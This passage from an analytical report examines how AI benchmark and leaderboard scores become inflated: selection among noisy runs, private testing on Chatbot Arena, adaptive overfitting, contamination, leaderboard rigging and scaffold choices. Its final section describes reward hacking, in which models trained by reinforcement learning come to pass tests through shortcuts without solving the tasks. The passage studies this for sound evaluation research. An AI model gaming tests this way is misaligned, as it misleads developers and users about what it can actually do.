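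A finished model's score can vary widely between runs when the model picks its words partly at random and the test is short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two mathematics competitions of 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is probably a gap between runs rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 runs would beat the average run by about 9 points with no change to the model.

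A simple precaution is to average several checkpoints instead of taking one. Heineman and colleagues tested this on a common practice, training small models on different datasets to predict which dataset will produce the best large model. With one checkpoint per model, the small models ranked 68.9% of dataset pairs in the same order as the larger models did, averaged across 30 tasks. Averaging the final checkpoints raised this to 71.3%.

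Changing the measurement helped more on some tasks. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, Heineman and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer. On a mathematics benchmark, models with 150 million and one billion parameters then agreed on 90% of pairs, up from 51%, which is no better than guessing. Small models solve so few of these problems that their right-or-wrong scores are almost entirely noise. The probability measure is less useful for comparing finished products, because their users care about the answers they receive.

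### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena let developers make this kind of selection on the leaderboard itself, out of public view. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the practice using about two million comparisons, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the investigation after noticing that one of the company's models appeared in few battles.

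*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for unreleased models by collecting 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 to Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. These attributions are approximate because a model can be wrong about its own origin. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 version attributes the 27 to "one provider" without naming Meta.

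A developer could see the private ratings, release whichever variant it preferred and leave the other results unpublished. According to the Arena statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the Llama 4 model that Meta entered was a version customised for human preference.

Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model's chance of winning a battle depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. The calculation assumes that the battles are a fair sample of each model's performance. Singh and colleagues point out that choosing the highest of several ratings violates this assumption, because the highest will on average be above the rating of a single entry.

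They simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants rose to 50. The paper reports the size of the effect inconsistently. In one passage, ten variants add about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants add about 50. By the multiples above, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 points among the measured ratings, and the second requires 27. A second simulation showed that a weaker family with many private entries could outrank a stronger family with one.

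Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers. One copy received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. They then entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

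The identical copies' ratings had error margins of about 20 points in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard deviation of about 11, so luck alone could easily produce the 17-point gap between them. The gap between the two larger variants is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

### Unequal access to Arena data

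Private testing also gave developers more data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt users send to that model, while one whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving its models. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

How often the Arena showed a model also mattered. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data over the whole period and OpenAI 20.4%. Eighty-three *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

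These prompts show what people ask in general, but they are also useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. A language model then judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

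| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a poor way to establish this, because a model can get better at open-ended conversation without learning more of the facts tested by a multiple-choice exam. New conversational prompts from outside the Arena would have been a better test.

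They also criticised how the Arena retired models. It had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, users' requests shifted over time from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking, because its rating still reflected the earlier tasks. Ratings can also become unreliable if retirements leave groups of models with few or no opponents in common.

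### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its strongest objection was that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of ratings themselves, so the 100-point gain was not a measurement of the Arena. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. A rating based on *V* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*V* points if the opponents are equally strong and there are no ties. That is about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points by luck. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain 22. Gains of this size can move a model past several close rivals but can't move a mediocre model to the top.

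LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. This is correct for the part of the bias that comes from luck. If a model received 3,000 votes while its developer was choosing and another 3,000 afterwards, the combined rating contains half the original inflation. But the leaderboard shows the inflated rating until the new votes arrive, and a model usually attracts the most attention in its first days.

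Choosing the variant that Arena voters really prefer gives an advantage that lasts as new votes come in. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if Arena votes represent what users want elsewhere. But if voters favour features such as length or a friendly tone more than they are worth, choosing by votes favours those features too, and the rating stays high however many people vote.

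LMArena replied that the ratings of the two identical copies did not differ meaningfully, since their intervals overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because a developer that can pick the higher of two ratings gains even when the difference is meaningless.

Other disagreements were partly about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of counting only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers *fully open-source* models, and the paper's May 2025 version reports open-weight models separately. Together the two categories make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard with an automated judge, not by human votes. The paper notes that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on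 one will gain as much on the other.

The two sides still disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It denied having an unstated policy and pointed to its March 2024 rules, in which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. LMArena promised in its reply that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not make this clear. Any developers who did not know they could do this would have benefited little from having the same permission as everyone else.

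The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue. LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model, but a developer can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. Willison added that the unpublished results would have helped outsiders judge how good a developer is at building models.

### What Arena has changed

LMArena, now called Arena, has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since 18 September 2025, a model that its developer tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" label after release until enough new votes arrive. The original plan applied the label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label warns readers about selection, but the selected score stays on the leaderboard while the new votes come in.

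Arena also changed how it collects and counts votes. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, and it discards surplus copies of the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September 2025, Arena still showed models with high or uncertain ratings more often (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described models' chances of being shown as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as extra exposure for new and leading models. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model elsewhere. Arena reports each model's rank along with the best and worst ranks that statistical uncertainty allows.

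Singh and colleagues considered two other changes most urgent. They wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit how many a developer can test, for instance to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple variants before release, if capacity allows, and receive the results privately.

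### When each score guides the next attempt

The discussion so far has covered candidates that existed before anyone saw a score. A developer can inflate its score much faster by using each result to design its next attempt. In machine learning, this is called *adaptive overfitting*.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate it with a contestant that knows nothing about the task. A competition has *n* hidden yes-or-no answers, and the organiser reports the accuracy of each submission. The contestant proceeds as follows:

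1. Submit many lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 hidden answers, a random list's score has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. Each of their answers is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote across the lists increases this advantage. The normal approximation gives the following scores for this procedure.

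| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote of the kept lists | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Choosing the best single list gains very little from more attempts. The majority vote's gain roughly doubles each time the number of submissions quadruples, because the reliability of a combined vote grows with the square root of the number of voters. In general, *k* submissions can produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*), whereas choosing among *k* candidates fixed in advance produces an error of order √(log *k*/*n*).

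Kaggle's public leaderboard was vulnerable to this attack because it reported every submission's score to five decimal places. The final ranking was based on other data. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack's final submission did very well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the rest. Kaggle also limited how often contestants could submit, which slows the attack without changing how it works.

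### How the Ladder limits feedback

The attack depends on learning whether each random list did slightly better or worse than chance. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, withholds that information. The organiser stores the contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin *η*, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of *η*. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score again.

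A contestant can learn little from the replies, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a score can improve by at least *η* only about 1/*η* times, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. This limits the number of different sequences of replies a contestant could receive. Within any one sequence, the submissions can be treated as fixed in advance, so the ordinary statistical bound applies, and Blum and Hardt extend it to all the sequences together.

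A smaller margin makes the published score more precise but allows more feedback. The best compromise is a margin of order *n*^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, which guarantees with high probability that the error is at most of order

**(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)**

The error here is the difference between the published best score and the true performance of the best submission so far. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it multiplies the Ladder's error bound by less than 1.26.

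The bound is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, *n*^(−1/3) is 6.3 points, far too large a margin for a close contest. Blum and Hardt therefore propose a practical version that sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two differ on 10% of 4,000 questions, the margin is half a point. They call the rule a heuristic because the usual assumptions behind such a significance test fail when earlier scores have influenced the submission. In their simulation, the rule showed only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

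No mechanism can remove selection bias completely. Blum and Hardt prove that an error of order √(log *k*/*n*) remains even if the contestant fixes all submissions in advance. This error grows with *k* at the same rate as the best of *N* noisy scores grows with *N*.

### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, years of competition on shared tests did less damage than this theory allows. Blum and Hardt recalculated the leaderboard for a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder and Kaggle's method gave nearly the same ranking, and neither showed much overfitting. Scores were generally slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, probably because the public data happened to contain more hard examples.

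In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public scores with scores on the private data across more than a hundred Kaggle contests. They also saw little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Models that had scored higher on the old test tended to lose less on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the later models, which benefited from the most feedback, should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

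One explanation is that most people don't use scores the way the attack does. Blum and Hardt suggest that a contestant who checks only whether the latest submission clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another is that competing models are alike. Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models make many of the same mistakes, and Blum and Hardt noticed this among the top photo-quality entries. When two models differ on few questions, luck can create only a small gap between their scores, so a test stays reliable over many more comparisons.

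How much selection can inflate a score also depends on the size of the test. ImageNet researchers usually compared models on 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on that many images is 0.2 points, compared with about 8 points on a 30-question mathematics competition. A developer that uses the competition to choose among language models can therefore inflate the score far more with the same number of attempts.

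The other explanations apply only partly here. Variants of one language model probably still make similar mistakes, which limits the damage from choosing among them. But Kaggle contestants didn't have the answers, could submit only a limited number of times and knew that other data would decide the prize. A developer with its own copy of a public benchmark can score every checkpoint and see which questions each one gets wrong. The Ladder can't help there because no organiser controls which scores the developer sees. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies are therefore good evidence that feedback from a large shared test does limited harm, but only for models that had not trained on the test questions.

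## Training for the test

Many benchmarks are on the web, where developers also collect training text, so a model may have been trained on the questions before it is tested on them. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions in the training data. It is the most obvious way for training to raise a score without raising capability, but training on material that contains none of the questions can have the same effect.

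### From copied questions to a chosen data mixture

Suppose one question on a benchmark is how much change a customer gets from $20 after buying three notebooks at $4 each. If the training data contain this question and its answer, the model can recall "$8" without doing any arithmetic, but that won't help it with other questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately overfitted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to public test data. In one configuration, it scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without gaining any meaningful ability to solve new ones. The best model on the HELM Lite leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 92.0%.

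Training data may contain a reworded copy of a test question, for example with notebooks changed to sandwiches. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that text-matching filters miss both such paraphrases and training sets derived from a benchmark without copying it word for word. Developers can search more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can rarely run such a check because they don't have the training data.

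*Training on the test task* means using training material that resembles a benchmark's tasks or format but doesn't contain its items, so a search for overlap won't find it. The material might be, for example, thousands of other shopping problems with worked solutions. These teach a model to solve word problems, which helps with new problems anywhere. They also teach it to lay out its answers the way the scorer requires, which helps only on tests with the same layout.

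A developer can train for a test without deliberately adding practice questions, by training models on several data mixtures, scoring each model on benchmarks and keeping the mixture that does best. This favours sources that happen to contain test-like material. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures through extensive experiments of this kind. The resulting model may be better at many things, or mainly at the tasks the benchmarks test.

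Preparation counts as legitimate learning to the extent that the gains carry over to new questions in a different form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are more lenient and consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

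### Older and newer models after equal preparation

To find out how much such preparation matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 openly available base models (models before post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023 because technical reports from about then on begin to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining. Moving the cutoff by a few months did not change the findings.

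Newer models often use more computing power, so a simple comparison of averages would be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

**A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r**

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* the computing power used in pretraining, *c* the level of log *C* below which models only guess, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

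The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, which is the idea behind the tune-before-test protocol. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points. Newer models improved little, and their lead became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both benchmarks.

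Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models scored higher because they had trained more on practice data. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained only some of the older models on this data, and those models outscored the rest by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. In the other, they trained both groups further on practice data, and the gap disappeared.

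The other experiment changed the question format. An evaluator can list four answers and ask for a letter, as MMLU does, or show only the question and check which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the second method, and newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers rewrote both as MMLU-style questions, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers scored MMLU by the second method, that lead disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU probably came from skill at multiple-choice questions, not from contamination or greater knowledge.

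The argument is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics, so if the newer models had already learned more of it, giving every model this training would erase a real lead along with any false one. The experiment shows that task-related data explain the lead, but someone who wants a model to do arithmetic without further training would still be better off with a newer one.

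Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places. Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia family, but after practice all three performed about as well as expected for their computing power. Models released since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy available at each level of computing power, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal practice cut that improvement to about a sixth of its size.

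A lack of preparation can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Without practice, models scored near chance on MMLU until they were about the size of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at the size of its 410-million-parameter model. Some of the apparent jump in ability therefore came from differences in when models learn to handle the test. A laboratory that compares small experimental models on such a test without preparing them may learn very little about which would be best when scaled up.

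All of this concerns base models from 2024 and earlier, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models. The study did not include the largest commercial models because it required the models' parameters and the amount of data they had trained on.

### Fresh questions of the same kind

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can write new questions like the old ones and see whether the model's score drops. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems that match the originals in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that accuracy fell by up to 8 points, while leading model families showed little or no gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports larger drops for some versions of Phi and Mistral.

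On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between scores on two such tests has a standard error of about 1.8. Luck could easily produce a gap of two points but not one of eight. However, the largest gap among many models probably overstates that model's true inflation, just as the best of many scores overstates true ability.

The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K questions also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was one cause. Later accounts disagree about the strength of this relationship. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a rank correlation of 0.36, whereas *Excess Separability* gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6. No model relied on memorisation alone, since all of them could solve some of the new problems. The new problems may also be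 harder in some way that nobody measured, which would explain part of the gap.

A small gap does not rule out that a model was trained on the questions. Memorizing the answers would add little to the score of a leading model that can already solve nearly every school arithmetic problem. Contamination might raise the same model's score more on a harder test, where it can't work out the answers.

In finance, *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) compares models' scores on older public benchmarks with their scores on new exam-style questions and on tasks about trading and technical analysis. Most models did worse on both new sets, some much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 had comparatively small drops. This resembles the GSM1k pattern, but the new tasks cover different material and may be harder, so the drops are not estimates of score inflation. Comparing the drops across models is more informative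 because all of them faced the same change in difficulty, though a model with a larger drop may be particularly weak at trading questions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends auditing each model separately and recording its public score, its score on matched new questions, the difference and the uncertainty. Correcting every model's score by the same average amount would leave the ranking as wrong as before, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

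### How many tasks a developer must train on

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this protects them from a developer that trains on a few. It treats a leaderboard as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are the candidates they rank. Training on a task's questions is like bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top of its list. Each bribe has a fixed price and leaves the order of the other candidates unchanged.

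The number of tasks a developer needs to train on depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Suppose that ten models compete on ten tasks. The leader comes first on every task, scoring 85% on eight of them and 60% on the other two, for an average of 80%. The developer's model comes fifth on every task, scoring 80% on the same eight and 50% on the other two, for an average of 74%. Suppose also that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100%.

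- **Arithmetic mean.** The model trails by 60 points in total. Training on one of its two weak tasks adds 50 points, so two tasks are enough.
- **Median.** The leader's median is 85%. The developer's model has to reach that on half the tasks, so it needs five. (With an even number of tasks, Gordienko and colleagues use the higher of the two middle scores.)
- **Pairwise majority.** The model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks, which again takes five.
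- **Mean win rate.** On each task, a model's win rate is the share of models, itself included, that it equals or beats. The leader's is 1 and the developer's model's is 0.6, a gap of 4 over ten tasks. Training on one task raises the model's win rate there by 0.4 and lowers the leader's by 0.1. The model therefore needs eight tasks to draw level.

Gordienko and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for two real leaderboards, taking each model in turn as the one to promote. One leaderboard had 22 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other had 4,507 models and the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the median number of tasks that a model needed to reach the top.

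| Rule | Invented example (10 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 5 | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 5 | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 8 | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These figures describe a typical model, which is far from first place. Models near the top need less training to get there. With an arithmetic mean, three of the 22 models on the MMLU leaderboard (14%) could finish first after training on at most five subjects. The three include the leader, which needs no training. With mean win rate, only the leader could finish first within that limit.

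Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard under mean win rate, so probably no method solves every large case quickly. This gives a leaderboard little practical protection, because they found the exact answer for both leaderboards with standard software, and a developer could do the same.

Their results are a good reason to avoid a plain average if the main worry is a developer that memorises a few whole tasks. They are less useful against milder preparation, because the calculations assume that training raises a task's score to 100% and affects no other task. Gordienko and colleagues describe these assumptions as favourable to the developer, but they also affect the comparison between rules. Suppose that training in the invented example adds only 5.5 points to a task. Training on all ten tasks would then add 55 points, and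 the developer needs 60 to come first under an average. Under mean win rate, it can still come first by training on the eight tasks where its model trails by 5 points. When models are close together, small gains across many tasks can help a developer more under mean win rate than under an average, and practice with a shared question format produces such gains.

Mean win rate also depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so adding a weak model can change the order of two strong ones. Small changes in scores can shift it too. For these reasons, Stanford's HELM project used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority doesn't depend on the other models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

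### A search for gaming that found no clear sign

If developers prepare for the benchmarks they publish, their models should do better on those than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for such a difference and found none that was statistically significant. The researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and was one of the developers it covered.

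Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

**score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))**

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* the benchmark's difficulty and *α_b* how steeply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The full dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

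Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a result on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten that none of the developers had reported. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, including one benchmark in both to keep the scales comparable, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. The capability estimates from the optimized-for group were 0.12 units higher on average, which Ho and colleagues equate to two months of progress.

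They then randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so a random division produced a gap at least as large about one time in five.

That is evidence against very large inflation across the industry, but the test can't rule out a moderate amount. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that their standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts gaps in both directions. A true gap would then have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to nine months of progress, for the test to detect it four times in five. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so inflation could reorder all of them without being detected.

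The method also misses some kinds of gaming. If every developer prepared equally well for a benchmark, all scores on it would rise, and the equation would treat the benchmark as easier instead of the models as inflated. Preparation that helps on both groups, such as practice with a common format or with coding tasks in general, would cancel out of the comparison. Ho and colleagues also left out models heavily optimised for one benchmark, which is sensible for measuring general progress but removes the clearest cases of gaming. Publishing a result is also a weak sign of preparation, because a developer can report a benchmark it never trained for, or prepare for one and not publish a disappointing score.

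The null result is therefore compatible with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that newer models had become better at a whole format. That improvement would raise scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks.

### Scaffolds and settings

A developer can also raise a model's score without further training by changing its *scaffold*, the software that gives an agent instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real Python projects, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Those differences are larger than many gaps between rival models.

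How evaluators connect to a model also affects its score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Evaluators often rely on outside companies to run open-weight models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some of these companies and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced many such differences to faults, including answers that stopped too early and refused requests that were counted as wrong answers. These faults affected new models most, when interest in their scores is highest.

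Changing the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the model's answers had less effect. One model's average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% under different settings, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is about 3 points. Epoch AI saw variation of this size even without changing anything. A developer that tried all the settings and published the best result would gain mostly from luck.

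Developers publish most leading models' scores themselves, and independent checks follow weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Developers can therefore choose favourable settings, but Epoch AI found that their published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. This is evidence against exaggerated reporting on a simple benchmark. It is little evidence about tests of agents, where the scaffold gives developers far more choices, and an independent run can't detect whether a model was trained for the test.

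Tuning a scaffold breaks no rule and often isn't gaming, since customers benefit too if they get the same scaffold with the product. It becomes gaming when the developer adjusts the scaffold to one benchmark's tasks and the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model invites this kind of adjustment and makes models hard to compare.

An evaluator can instead use one scaffold for every model. The Center for AI Safety does this on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, giving all models the same command-line scaffold without specialised tools (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This makes the comparison fairer but may underestimate what a model can do in the product its developer sells. A common scaffold can also favour a model that was trained with similar tools. If the evaluator improves the scaffold, scores are no longer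 comparable over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a higher score after that date may be partly due to the scaffold.

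## What models learn when checkpoints are trained and selected on a score

Unlike a scaffold, reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by changing the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the better-scoring attempts more common. Some attempts may earn credit in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and training makes that behaviour more common too. A developer that then releases the highest-scoring checkpoint may favour the same behaviour again.

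### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose a model faces a set of hard coding tasks. On 99% of its attempts, it works on the problem and passes the tests 40% of the time. On the other 1%, it uses a shortcut that passes the tests 90% of the time without solving the problem. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed, so each approach's share of the next round's attempts equals its share of those passes. The ratio of shortcuts to genuine attempts grows by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, every round.

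| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Score | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 37% | 58% | 25% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 1% |

The score more than doubles while the share of attempts that solve a task falls almost to zero. The model's genuine attempts still succeed 40% of the time, so it has kept its ability, but it now makes so few of them that a customer would be better off with the original model.

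The shortcut spreads because genuine work often fails. If genuine attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the ratio of shortcuts to genuine attempts would shrink by about 5% a round. If they succeeded 5% of the time, it would grow eighteenfold. Training therefore favours hacking most on tasks that are too hard for the model, or impossible because of a mistake in the task. Reinforcement can strengthen a shortcut only if the model sometimes tries it.

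A developer choosing between finished checkpoints compares whole models instead of single attempts. Suppose checkpoint X solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, while checkpoint Y solves 50% and gets unearned credit on another 15%. A developer that goes by the score picks Y, which scores 65% to X's 60%. Selection can't produce a habit that no checkpoint has. Unlike reinforcement, it lets the developer use a different scorer from the one used in training. If the developer uses the same scorer for both, selection favours whichever checkpoint learned to exploit that scorer best.

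### Too much optimisation against a reward model

To score essays and advice, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's, which they treated as the true reward.

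They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the output away from the original model's by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain in true reward followed a simple curve for each method:

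**best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)**

**reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

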